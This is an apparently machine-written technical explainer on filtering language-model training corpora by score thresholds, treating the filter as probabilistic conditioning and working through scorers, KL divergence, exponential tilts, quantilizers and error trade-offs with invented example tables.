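# Filtering Language Model Training Data by a Score Threshold, Seen as Conditioning on Acceptable Documents

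## What does a score filter do to a training corpus?

Threshold filtering is a way to prepare a language model's training text. A program gives each document a score meant to express how acceptable it is, and the developer discards every document that scores below a chosen threshold. Developers use this method to remove insults and pornography, and also text they merely judge to be poor. The remaining documents follow the original distribution conditioned on passing the filter.

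### Corpus, pretraining and imitation

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token of a text, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or sometimes a single character. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train the model on a very large, general collection of text, the pretraining corpus. Later, much smaller stages teach it to follow instructions. Most large corpora start from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, put the archive at around 250 billion pages in late 2023, with another 3 to 5 billion added each month. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, extracted 240 trillion tokens of text from everything Common Crawl had gathered before 2023. Much web text is boilerplate, error messages and abuse.

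Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters to minimize its average loss over the corpus, without distinguishing good text from bad. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the token that comes next. Statisticians call minimizing this average maximum likelihood, because the same parameters maximize the probability of the whole corpus.

The quantity that training reduces has a name, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Suppose that in some corpus "morning" follows "good" nine times in ten and "evening" follows it once in ten, while a half-trained model gives each word a probability of one half. For each outcome, take the logarithm of the corpus probability divided by the model probability, then average these logarithms using the corpus probabilities as weights:

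0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.368 nats

A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If the model also gave 0.9 and 0.1, both logarithms would be zero and so would the divergence. The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and swapping corpus and model gives 0.511 nats.

The model's average loss in this example is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Of that, 0.325 nats come from the unpredictability of the corpus, which no model can remove, and the other 0.368 are the KL divergence from corpus to model. The loss always splits this way, so lowering it on a fixed corpus lowers the divergence by the same amount. An ideal model would reproduce the patterns in its corpus in the same proportions. If one document in ten were abusive, about one in ten of the documents it produced without a prompt would be abusive too. Real models fall short of this because their size and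 data are finite, but Albalak and colleagues note that a model generally does well on new text from regions where its training text is dense. A developer who wants the model to imitate something else can therefore change the corpus and leave the training procedure alone.

### The filter step by step

Each document x gets a score s(x), with higher scores for more acceptable documents. The developer keeps only the documents that score at least a threshold t, then trains on them in the ordinary way. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of selection as a special case of reweighting, in which every retained example gets the same probability and every other example gets zero.

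A document that barely passes the filter counts as much in training as the highest-scoring one, because the score has no further use after the comparison with the threshold. A discarded document adds no term to the loss, so training does not directly penalize its text. The model's probability for that text falls only because probabilities must sum to one and training raises the probability of the retained text.

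Because the web is so large, developers usually chain several filters and first run those that need the least compute. Albalak and colleagues cite a speed of 1,000 documents per second on a single processor core for one widely used language detector. At that speed, 200 billion pages would take roughly 56,000 core-hours. Heavier scorers need GPUs. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports using 6,000 GPU-hours to apply one classifier to 15 trillion tokens.

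### What each kind of scorer returns

The crudest scorers are lists. Some developers drop every page from a blocklist of web addresses. Others drop every page that contains a forbidden word, as the makers of C4, a widely used web corpus, did with a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". A word list scores each page as either clean or not clean, regardless of context. Albalak and colleagues relay a warning that these lists throw out legal and medical pages. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) reports that "bitch" appeared often in a set of historical newspapers and always meant a female dog or some other animal. Similar filters count something and compare the count with a limit, for example by dropping pages with fewer than 50 words or more than 100,000.

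Toxicity classifiers return a graded number. The best known is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run since 2017. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service returns a value between 0 and 1 for toxicity and for each of several narrower attributes, such as insult, threat and profanity. Higher values mean more toxic text, so a score in the sense used here would be one minus the toxicity value.

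The meaning of a Perspective score is disputed. According to Perspective's documentation, as a user quoted it on GitHub, a score of 0.8 indicates that eight readers in ten would find the comment toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reject that reading. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a data set that was half toxic and half not, a mixture unlike any real corpus, so they argue that a score corresponds neither to how common harm is nor to how far annotators agree. They also report that the service scored only the first 501 characters of each input, an undocumented limit that means a long web page is scored on its opening paragraph alone. Google and DeepMind have both reported filtering pretraining text with the service, which will close on 31 December 2026 according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

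The company Unitary trained the models in Detoxify, an open-source alternative, on data from three public competitions that Jigsaw organised. A single word can change its scores greatly. In Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?*, the sentence "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scores 99.70% for toxicity, and the same sentence without "stupid" scores 0.05%.

Quality classifiers score documents by their resemblance to good text rather than by signs of bad text. Li and colleagues trained theirs with fastText, a tool for building small, fast text classifiers, on about 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages. The other half was a reference set of trusted text, made up of synthetic instructions and answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The classifier was trained to distinguish the two halves, and its score is its confidence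 that a page belongs with the reference set. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that this set is mostly question-and-answer text and contains no encyclopedias or books.

The notion of quality can also come from a language model. For FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of the FineWeb corpus, the developers used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to grade 460,000 web pages for educational value from 0 to 5. They then trained a much smaller model to predict the grades and ran it over the whole corpus. Arnett and colleagues built their toxicity classifier, Celadon, in a similar way from grades by Llama 3.1. Celadon gives five grades, each from 0 to 3, one for violence and one for each of four kinds of discrimination.

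### Absolute and percentile thresholds

FineWeb-Edu uses an absolute threshold, keeping only pages with a predicted grade of at least 3, so the volume of text kept depends on the corpus. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that a threshold of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, while a threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion. Li and colleagues instead used a percentile, keeping the top 10% of documents by classifier score after comparing models trained on the top 10%, 15% and 20%. A percentile fixes the volume in advance, and the minimum score then depends on the corpus.

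The choice matters because scores rarely spread evenly over their range. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports quality scores that bunch near zero with a long flat tail. With such scores, an absolute cut at 0.5 could remove nearly everything. In *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), whose developers scored individual lines, the scores bunch at the high end. Only 8% of lines fall below 0.50 and 25% below 0.90, so raising the cut from 0.50 to 0.90 would remove about three times as many lines. Absolute cuts also depend on the scorer staying the same. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version of Perspective, the number of prompts above the toxicity cut fell by 49%.

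Neither kind of threshold has a natural value. Hartmann and colleagues call the common Perspective cut-off of 0.7 ad hoc and say that researchers often don't report it. Thresholds for language detection have fallen from a 0.99 probability of English for C4 to 0.65 and 0.5 for two later corpora. Albalak and colleagues suspect this is partly because larger models need more text.

Developers often apply several scores at once. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes fixed minimums for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, where failing any one removes the document. This rule cut 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) kept only documents above the median on each of three scores. If the three scores were independent, one document in eight would survive, and if they ranked documents identically, half would. A rule with several minimums is equivalent to a single threshold on a combined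 score. To compute the combined score, each minimum is subtracted from its score and the smallest difference is taken. The rule keeps the document if that difference is zero or more.

### Whole documents, lines and tokens

The filters discussed so far judge whole documents, which is crude when a page mixes good and bad text. *FLUX* (2026) argues that all-or-nothing verdicts on documents systematically discard good text in noisy pages. It deletes boilerplate lines individually and rejects a whole page only if this removes more than 5% of the page's tokens. The FinerWeb-10BT team scored every line with a classifier. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens and reports that token-level classifiers generalised well from poor labels, while document-level classifiers did not. *Edu-QuRating* scores chunks of 512 tokens and averages the results into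 one score per document, so a strong chunk can make up for a weak one.

Filtering by document keeps a subset of the published texts, while filtering by sentence or line deletes parts of them and can leave texts that never existed before. Strictly, then, "conditioning on acceptable documents" describes only filtering by document. Describing sentence or line filtering as conditioning requires a smaller unit than the document.

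### One forum post, four verdicts

The table gives scores for an invented post from a bicycle forum: "Don't be as stupid as I was. I put the crank bolt in dry and it seized. Warm the arm with a hair dryer for five minutes, then turn the puller a quarter at a time until it gives." The scores are invented too, though the rules resemble real ones.

| Scorer | Result for the post | Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
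| Word list | no listed word | discard on any match | kept |
| Toxicity classifier | toxicity 0.82, so s = 0.18 | absolute, s ≥ 0.3 | discarded |
| fastText quality classifier | s = 0.06 | top 10%, here s ≥ 0.04 | kept |
| Classifier trained on a language model's grades | grade 2 of 5 | absolute, grade ≥ 3 | discarded |

The toxicity rule reverses the usual 0.7 cut-off and keeps documents that score below it. The post fails because its writer uses the word "stupid" about himself, and it would probably pass without that word. Its fastText score is low in absolute terms but higher than most of the web's, which puts it in the top 10%. If the developer added a million textbook chapters to the corpus, the cut-off for the top 10% might rise to 0.09, and the same post would no longer qualify. A developer who required all four passes would remove it in any case. A filter that worked by sentence would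 delete the opening and keep a tidy repair instruction.

Once the filter removes the post, the model can learn its advice about the hair dryer only from another page. The corpus also loses one example of "stupid" used in rueful self-mockery, which only context distinguishes from an insult.

### What the developer has to settle

Across a whole corpus, such small losses raise the questions of how much text a developer can spare and which text the filter removes. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues' finished corpus holds 2.1% of the tokens in their original pool. In the cross-lingual experiments, a 10% cut left so little Arabic text that the researchers repeated it ten times. The FineWeb-Edu classifier favoured pages on education and history over pages on business, entertainment and travel, although nobody had designed it to select by subject.

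It is also unclear what a model fails to learn when a kind of text is missing, including whether a model trained on little abusive text can still recognise abuse. A threshold ignores differences in score on either side of the cutoff, so a cutoff of 0.30 gives documents scoring 0.31 and 0.99 equal weight and discards one scoring 0.29. A developer could instead give better documents more weight, or keep everything and label the bad parts, but would have to test whether either method produces a better model.

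## Why does filtering amount to conditioning on an event?

Conditioning a probability distribution on an event means keeping only the outcomes in which the event happened and rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. For example, each face of a fair die has probability 1/6. Given that the roll was even, 2, 4 and 6 each have probability 1/3 and the odd faces have probability zero. A threshold filter does the same to a corpus. The outcome is a document drawn at random, and the event is that the document scored at least t.

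### The filtered distribution

Write p(x) for the probability of drawing document x from the original corpus. The expression 1[s(x) ≥ t], called an indicator, equals 1 if the document passes the filter and 0 if it fails. The pass rate Z is the total probability of the documents that pass, where Σ stands for a sum over all documents:

Z = Σ p(x) · 1[s(x) ≥ t]

The filtered distribution is then

p_t(x) = p(x) · 1[s(x) ≥ t] / Z

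Bayes' rule gives the same formula. The probability of x, given that the document passed, equals the probability that x passes times p(x), divided by the overall probability of passing, Z. Whether a document passes depends only on the document, so the probability that x passes is either 1 or 0, which is the indicator. Drawing documents from the unfiltered corpus until one passes also gives this formula. The chance of ending with an acceptable document x on the first draw is p(x), on the second (1 − Z) · p(x), on the third (1 − Z)² · p(x), and so on, and these chances sum to p(x) / Z.

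The event is defined by the score, so "acceptable" means only that a document's score reached t. A sneering post with no rude words may still reach t, and conditioning then keeps it along with the harmless posts.

A corpus of five kinds of text, with invented shares and scores, makes the effect easy to follow. The threshold is 0.5.

| Kind of text | Score | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
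| Reference articles | 0.9 | 10% | 14.3% |
| News | 0.8 | 20% | 28.6% |
| Forum talk | 0.6 | 40% | 57.1% |
| War memoirs | 0.4 | 20% | 0% |
| Abuse | 0.1 | 10% | 0% |

The pass rate is 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.70, so the share of each kept kind of document grows by a factor of 1 / 0.70, or about 1.43. The mean score rises from 0.58 to 0.70.

Ordinary training on the kept documents fits a model to p_t. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, write the filter as a training objective. A document contributes its log-probability under the model if the average score of its sentences or lines exceeds t, and zero otherwise. Averaged over the whole corpus, this objective equals Z times the average log-probability of the kept documents. Z does not depend on the model's parameters, so the parameters that maximize the objective are the ones that best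 fit p_t. In their experiments, they deleted the failing documents and made several passes over the rest, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, also write the distribution of text that passes a quality classifier as an indicator times the web's distribution, divided by Z. Their indicator, however, depends on how much more likely a page is in the reference set than on the web. They assume that a model with unlimited capacity reproduces this distribution exactly. Results about p_t therefore describe the training target and hold for a trained model only to the extent that it matches that target.

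### A reward with two values

A developer could also reweight documents without removing any. An exponential tilt multiplies each document's probability by exp(r(x) / β), where r(x) is a reward and β sets how strongly the reward counts:

p_β(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x) / β) / Z_β

The constant Z_β makes the probabilities sum to one. Now let r be an indicator reward that equals 1 for acceptable documents and 0 for all others. Then Z_β = Z · exp(1/β) + (1 − Z), and dividing numerator and denominator by exp(1/β) gives

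acceptable documents: p(x) / (Z + (1 − Z) · exp(−1/β))

other documents: p(x) · exp(−1/β) / (Z + (1 − Z) · exp(−1/β))

As β approaches zero, so does exp(−1/β). The upper expression then tends to p(x) / Z and the lower one to zero, so the tilt becomes the filter. In the example corpus, the memoirs and the abuse together start at 30%, and their share falls quickly as β decreases.

| β | Share of memoirs and abuse |
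|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.29% |
| 0.1 | 0.002% |

Any other pair of rewards would work, because only the gap between them matters. If the gap is infinite, no limit is needed. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak lets rewards range from minus infinity to 0 and treats exp(r(x)) as the probability that text x is acceptable. By Bayes' rule, the tilt with β = 1 is then the distribution of text conditioned on being acceptable. A hard filter is the case where each probability is 1 or 0, so the reward is 0 or minus infinity.

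The limit yields the filter only because the indicator reward gives all acceptable documents the same maximum reward. If the developer used the score itself as the reward and let β shrink, the example corpus would end up containing only reference articles.

This tilt is also the answer to a problem that developers pose when they train a finished model further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict which of two responses people prefer, and the language model then learns to produce text with high reward. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Written for a new distribution π and an original distribution p, the objective to maximize is

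J(π) = average of r(x) under π − β · KL(π ‖ p)

where KL(π ‖ p) averages ln(π(x) / p(x)) with π's probabilities as weights. The definition of p_β implies that r(x) = β · ln(Z_β · p_β(x) / p(x)). Substituting this into J makes the terms in ln p(x) cancel and leaves

J(π) = β · ln Z_β − β · KL(π ‖ p_β)

The first term does not depend on π, and a divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals p_β. Korbak proves this and concludes that the penalty turns reward maximization into Bayesian inference, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

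The penalty is essential for this because, without it, a model that repeated one harmless sentence forever would receive the full indicator reward. Korbak cites experiments in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which text similarly became less fluent and more repetitive. With the penalty, repeating a single document that had a probability of one in a million incurs a penalty of 13.8 nats, compared with 0.357 nats for the filtered version of the example corpus.

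Filtering and penalized reinforcement learning can both aim at this kind of target, but they minimize different divergences. Training on filtered text minimizes KL(p_t ‖ π), which averages over the kept documents, while optimizing J minimizes a divergence that averages over the model's own output. Both reach the target if the model can represent it exactly, but otherwise the difference matters. Suppose a model follows p_t in 99% of its documents and produces the kinds of text the filter discards in the other 1%. Then KL(p_t ‖ π) is −ln 0.99, about 0.010 nats per document, which is too little to notice in the loss on a thousand-token document. KL(π ‖ p_t) is infinite, because the model gives some probability to text that the target excludes entirely. So a filter can guarantee that the training data contains no unacceptable documents, but training on that data barely penalizes a model that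 still produces a few of them.

Korbak distinguishes two ways conditioning can fail. The target may not match what people want, or training may not reach the target. For a filter, the first failure is a bad score and the second is an imperfect model, and better training would fix only the second.

### The nearest distribution without unacceptable documents

A developer who wanted no unacceptable documents could choose from endlessly many distributions, including the one that repeats a single harmless sentence. The filtered distribution is the one that lies closest to the original corpus. To prove this, let q be any distribution that gives zero probability to every document scoring below t. On the documents that q does contain, p(x) = Z · p_t(x), from the definition of p_t. Therefore

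KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) · ln( q(x) / (Z · p_t(x)) ) = KL(q ‖ p_t) − ln Z

Only KL(q ‖ p_t) depends on q. It is zero if q equals p_t and positive otherwise, because ln u ≤ u − 1 for every positive u, with equality only at u = 1. Setting u = p_t(x) / q(x) and averaging under q gives −KL(q ‖ p_t) ≤ 0. So p_t is the unique choice closest to the corpus, at a distance of −ln Z.

At Z = 0.70 this distance is 0.357 nats. If a developer preferred equal thirds of reference articles, news and forum talk, that mixture would lie 0.511 nats from the corpus. Excluding the memoirs and the abuse accounts for 0.357 of this, and changing the proportions of the three remaining types accounts for 0.154. Keeping only the reference articles would give a distance of −ln 0.10, or 2.303 nats, as would any other cut to the top 10%, such as the one Li and colleagues chose for their corpus.

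The order of the arguments in the divergence matters because KL(p ‖ q) is infinite for every q that excludes something the corpus contains, so it cannot be used to rank filters.

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, reached this result from the more general problem of changing what a trained model writes while staying as close to it as possible. Some of their constraints, which they call pointwise, apply to every text, such as that each one must be about sports. Others apply to the whole collection, such as that half the texts must mention a female character. Using a theorem by Csiszár and Shields, they show that exactly one distribution satisfies the constraints with the least divergence from the original, and that exponential tilts can approximate it as closely as one likes. When all the constraints are pointwise, this distribution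 is the original times an indicator, up to a constant. Their theorem also contains the identity used in the proof above, which they call Pythagorean because its divergences add like squared lengths in a right-angled triangle.

Their experiments show how large −ln Z can become. One set required every text from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to contain a given word. "US" appears in about one in a hundred of its texts, "Paris" in one in a thousand and "vampire" in one in ten thousand. The nearest distribution whose texts all contain the word is therefore about 4.6, 6.9 or 9.2 nats from GPT-2, respectively.

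Khalifa and colleagues also had to train a second model to approximate their target distribution, because their formula gives the target probability of any text up to a constant but does not produce texts. A developer with a corpus doesn't need a second model, since deleting the failing documents leaves a sample from p_t. If the original documents were independent draws from some larger source, the kept ones are independent draws from that source conditioned on passing, though only a fraction Z of the original number remain.

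The same framework applies when developers run several filters in a row. Khalifa and colleagues prove, following Csiszár, that imposing some constraints and then the rest gives the same result as imposing them all at once. For filters, the indicators multiply and the KL divergences of the successive steps add. In the example corpus, a cut at 0.3 removes the abuse and keeps 90% of the documents, for a KL divergence of 0.105 nats. A cut at 0.5 on what remains removes the memoirs and keeps 77.8%, which adds 0.251 nats. The total is 0.357 nats, the same as for a single cut at 0.5. The order of the filters doesn't matter if the thresholds are absolute. It can matter with percentile thresholds, because "the top half" after one filter is a different set of documents than it was before.

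### Which kinds of text can grow

If documents x and y both pass, the filter divides their probabilities by the same Z, so p_t(x) / p_t(y) = p(x) / p(y). Forum talk is twice as common as news both before and after the filter, even though news has the higher score.

In practice, a kind of text seldom passes or fails as a whole. If a fraction z of it passes, its share of the corpus changes by the factor z / Z, so the share grows if z is above the overall pass rate Z and shrinks if z is below it. Suppose a quarter of the war memoirs in the example had scored 0.5 or more. The overall pass rate would then be 0.75, and memoirs would fall from 20% of the corpus to 6.7%, a third of their former share. Since z can't exceed 1, no kind of text can grow its share by more than a factor of 1/Z.

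This bound holds for any way of sorting documents into kinds, including ways the developer never considered. It is also the central property of quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015 to limit the damage when an AI system optimizes an imperfect objective. A quantilizer ranks actions by the objective, keeps the top fraction q of a trusted base distribution, such as the actions people usually take, and picks one at random. Filtering a corpus at pass rate Z applies the same operation to documents. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that a quantilizer never chooses any action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does.

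The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), which announces Taylor's work, explains that an agent picking from the top 10% of actions incurs at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and one picking from the top 1% at most 100 times. For a corpus, suppose that one document in a thousand contains a false medical claim that the score can't detect. After a cut to the top 10%, at most one in a hundred of the remaining documents will contain such a claim, and the share reaches that limit only if every such document passes.

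The bound does not limit losses, so a kind of text can shrink to nothing, as the memoirs did. Carey states the corresponding limit precisely for quantilizers, whose guarantee requires that the hidden part of an action's value, which the objective leaves out, cannot be arbitrarily large and positive. Similarly, in a corpus, a few documents of enormous hidden value might balance a good deal of hidden harm, so that the corpus looked fine on average. A filter could then remove the valuable documents and keep the harmful ones.

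Where the bound applies, a threshold gives the highest mean score the bound allows. In the example corpus, no reweighting that raises each document's probability by at most a factor of 1.43 can have a mean score above 0.70, the mean after filtering. This is because the filter already gives the largest permitted weight to the highest-scoring 70% of the corpus and none to the rest. If the developer wants to limit the divergence from the corpus instead of the increase in any one document's probability, an exponential tilt on the score can reach the same mean with a smaller divergence.

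### What the model inherits token by token

Because a language model predicts one token at a time, the effect of a filter has to show up in those predictions.

Let h be a prefix, meaning the tokens at the start of a document up to some point. Write V(h) for the chance that a document drawn from the unfiltered corpus passes the filter, given that it begins with h. Before the first token V equals Z, and at the end of a document it is 1 or 0. The filtered probability that a document begins with h is the sum of p(x) / Z over all acceptable documents that begin with it, which is p(h) · V(h) / Z. Dividing this expression for the prefix h followed by a token y by the same expression for h alone gives the next-token probability:

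p_t(y | h) = p(y | h) · V(hy) / V(h)

Filtering multiplies each token's original probability by the chance that the document will be acceptable once that token is added, divided by the chance before it was added. Tokens that raise this chance become more frequent, and tokens that lower it become rarer.

Suppose 100 documents in the example corpus begin with "The soldiers", 40 of them news and 60 memoirs. Then V(h) is 0.40. The numbers in the table are again invented, and each word counts as one token.

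| Next word | News | Memoirs | Probability before | V after the word | Probability after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| advanced | 20 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| screamed | 1 | 19 | 0.20 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| any other | 19 | 31 | 0.50 | 0.380 | 0.475 |

Filtering makes the word "screamed" eight times rarer, although nobody objected to the word and no classifier scored it on its own. In this corpus it mostly occurs in memoirs, and the memoirs failed the filter. A model trained on the filtered text will therefore write about soldiers the way newspapers do.

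The probability of "advanced" after this prefix grew by a factor of 1.67. This can exceed 1/Z, which is 1.43, because 1/Z limits only the growth of shares of the whole corpus. After a given prefix the limit is 1/V(h), here 2.5. If almost every document with a certain opening failed, the few that passed entirely determine what follows that opening in the filtered corpus. Suppose one document in a hundred with some hateful opening passed, perhaps because it was a court report that began with a quotation. A word that followed the opening only in that report would then become a hundred times more likely after it.

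When these factors are multiplied along a complete document, the V in each numerator cancels the V in the next denominator, so filtering multiplies a kept document's probability by exactly 1/Z. For a thousand-token document, the 0.357 nats average less than 0.0004 nats per token, but most of the adjustment falls on the words that reveal what kind of document it is.

Several methods apply the same formula to a model trained on all the data, by changing its predictions as it generates text. V is hard to calculate exactly because, as *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) notes, this would require summing over exponentially many possible continuations. *TRACE* instead approximates the language model with a simpler statistical model for which the sum is manageable. *FUDGE* (2021), by Yang and Klein, trains a predictor that estimates, from an unfinished text, the probability that the finished text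 will have the desired property. It then adds the logarithm of that estimate to the model's raw score for each candidate token, which amounts to multiplying the token's probability by V(hy). The denominator V(h) is the same for every candidate, so rescaling the probabilities to sum to one accounts for it. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) describes this as approximate sampling from the model conditioned on the property, and points out that the predictor must use very little compute because it has to run for every candidate token. In practice it runs only on the few most likely candidates. *GeDi* (2020) estimates V for all the candidates at once by applying Bayes' rule to the predictions of a language model trained on labelled text.

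Filtering the corpus avoids this work during generation, because the kept documents already contain the effect of V and the model learns it in training. One can instead generate whole documents from an unfiltered model and reject those that score below t, which Korbak lists as the simplest generation-time method. If both models fitted their training text perfectly, the two methods would produce the same distribution. In the example corpus, rejection would take an average of 1.43 attempts per accepted document.

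### Openings that no kept document contains

The next-token formula fails when V(h) is zero. Suppose every document in the corpus that begins "Listen, you worthless" is abusive, and the filter rejects them all. The filtered distribution then gives this opening zero probability, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Conditioning on an event does not define the next-token probabilities after an opening that never occurs together with that event.

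During training, the kept text places no direct constraint on how the model continues an opening that appears only in removed documents. Two models that agree on every prefix in the kept documents have exactly the same loss, even if one continues an insult and the other apologises for it. A neural network still returns next-token probabilities when a user types such an opening, and these depend on how the network generalises from the openings it did see. Removing the abuse doesn't add any examples of polite replies to it.

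The indicator reward gives a different answer for every β above zero. Only rejected documents share this opening, so they all have a reward of 0, and the tilt multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Their relative odds don't change. Given the opening, p_β therefore continues exactly as the original corpus did, with more abuse, however small β becomes, even though the tilt converges to the filter over whole documents. Rejecting finished texts fails in another way here, because an ideal unfiltered model started on this opening would never produce an acceptable document.

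In practice the line between seen and unseen openings is less sharp, because most prompts longer than a sentence occur in no corpus, filtered or not, and a model has to generalise from similar text. The filter changes which similar text is available. After an insult, a model trained on the full corpus can draw on many other insults and what people wrote next, while a model trained on the filtered corpus has to extrapolate from news and forum talk. How well it does so can only be measured by experiments on trained models, because the formula for p_t does not determine it.

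## Which errors does the choice of threshold trade against each other?

A filter conditions on scores, which contain mistakes, so it keeps some unacceptable documents and removes some acceptable ones. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, notes that a training pool with "0%" unsafe images is 0% only according to the classifier that built it. That classifier had missed little, since three other classifiers agreed in labeling only 0.1% of the images unsafe. Models trained on such pools still produced unsafe images at rates of 13% to 23%, so clean training data doesn't guarantee clean output.

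### Bad text kept and good text lost

Let b be the share of the corpus that is truly unacceptable. A filter's catch rate c is the share of unacceptable documents it discards, and its false removal rate f is the share of acceptable documents it discards. The filter therefore discards a fraction b · c + (1 − b) · f of the corpus.

Pass rate: Z = 1 − b · c − (1 − b) · f

Residual bad share, the unacceptable part of the kept text: b · (1 − c) / Z

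Acceptable part of the discarded text: (1 − b) · f / (1 − Z)

Raising t discards more of both the acceptable and the unacceptable documents, so c and f rise together. Raising c without raising f takes a better classifier. The table applies the formulas to an invented corpus of 10,000 documents, 5% of them unacceptable, at two thresholds for the same classifier.

| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
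|---|---|---|
| Catch rate c | 80% | 95% |
| False removal rate f | 10% | 30% |
| Unacceptable documents discarded | 400 of 500 | 475 of 500 |
| Acceptable documents discarded | 950 of 9,500 | 2,850 of 9,500 |
| Pass rate Z | 86.5% | 66.8% |
| Residual bad share | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Acceptable part of the discarded text | 70% | 86% |

Even the lenient threshold removes about 2.4 acceptable documents for each unacceptable one, because acceptable documents outnumber unacceptable ones by 19 to 1. Moving to the strict threshold removes another 75 unacceptable documents and another 1,900 acceptable ones, or about 25 acceptable documents for each unacceptable one.

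Whether the strict filter is worthwhile depends on how the developer weighs the two errors. Suppose keeping one unacceptable document does K times as much damage as losing one acceptable document. The lenient filter then beats no filter if K is above 2.4, and the strict filter beats the lenient one if K is above 25. This calculation assumes that every document has a fixed value, although a document matters more in a small corpus.

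Arnett and colleagues judged the two errors to be nearly equally harmful. Their corpus consists of public-domain books and newspapers, many from the 18th and 19th centuries, and they cannot replace discarded texts with similar ones. They therefore set lenient limits on the summed grades from their classifier, Celadon. A text with a total of 3 or less gets no treatment unless a single category accounts for all 3 points, and only a total of 7 or more marks it as toxic.

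### Why benchmark scores mislead

Developers usually measure a classifier's performance on a test set, where bad text is often far more common than in a web corpus. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo, given extra context, caught 79.1% of toxic comments and wrongly flagged 21.2% of harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged comments that were toxic, was above 0.79. These figures imply that at least half of the test comments were toxic. If only 5% of the documents in a corpus were toxic, the same error rates would give a precision of 0.16, so 84% of the discarded documents would be harmless.

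GPT-4.1, without the extra context, made the opposite trade. Its precision was 0.94, but it missed more than 40% of the toxic comments.

Accuracy is also a poor measure when bad text is rare. About 98% of Celadon's training samples had a grade of 0 for discrimination against disabled people, and the classifier reached 98.5% accuracy in that category. Arnett and colleagues point out that it could do this well by predicting 0 most of the time. When they weighted accuracy to account for the rarity of higher grades, it fell to about 70%.

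Even with a perfect classifier, a percentile threshold causes errors when the share of bad text differs from the share removed. *Apertus* (2025), which describes the training of a multilingual open model, reports removing the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages. If 1% of the documents in one language were toxic, at least 80% of the documents removed there would be acceptable. If 10% were toxic, a perfect classifier would still leave 5.3% of the remaining documents toxic.

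### Scoring documents by a hateful phrase

*Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (Ngo, Raterink and colleagues, 2021), from the company Cohere, was an early attempt to improve on word lists. The team wrote hateful or partisan sentences, such as "Antifa is anti-American," which they called trigger phrases. They placed each phrase after the opening of each document and used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to compute the phrase's log-likelihood there. A high log-likelihood suggests that the document expresses similar views. After applying a word list, they discarded every document for which any phrase had a log-likelihood above −4.0. With the sign reversed, so that higher scores are more acceptable, this is a threshold of t = 4.0.

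Eleven colleagues then read samples from both sides of the threshold. They labelled 9.43% of the documents marked for removal as harmful, compared with 0.66% of those marked to keep. Of the documents marked for removal, another 5.86% discussed or opposed hateful views and 83.16% were harmless, so about 89% were acceptable. One page that scored −3.99 for the Antifa phrase, just over the threshold, contained a website's rules for keeping comments civil.

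These labels also give a rough estimate of the catch rate. The paper describes the documents marked for removal as the top 10% by likelihood, which would make about 1.5% of the corpus harmful and the catch rate about 61%. However, the finished corpus was only 3.7% smaller than the original. If the labels describe that smaller set of removed documents, the catch rate was about 35%.

Ngo and colleagues trained models with 355 million parameters on differently filtered versions of the corpus. They measured accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and used Perspective API to score the maximum toxicity of generated text.

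| Training text | LAMBADA accuracy | Maximum toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 67.99% | 0.93 |
| Word list | 62.19% | 0.88 |
| Word list, then trigger phrases | 67.54% | 0.78 |

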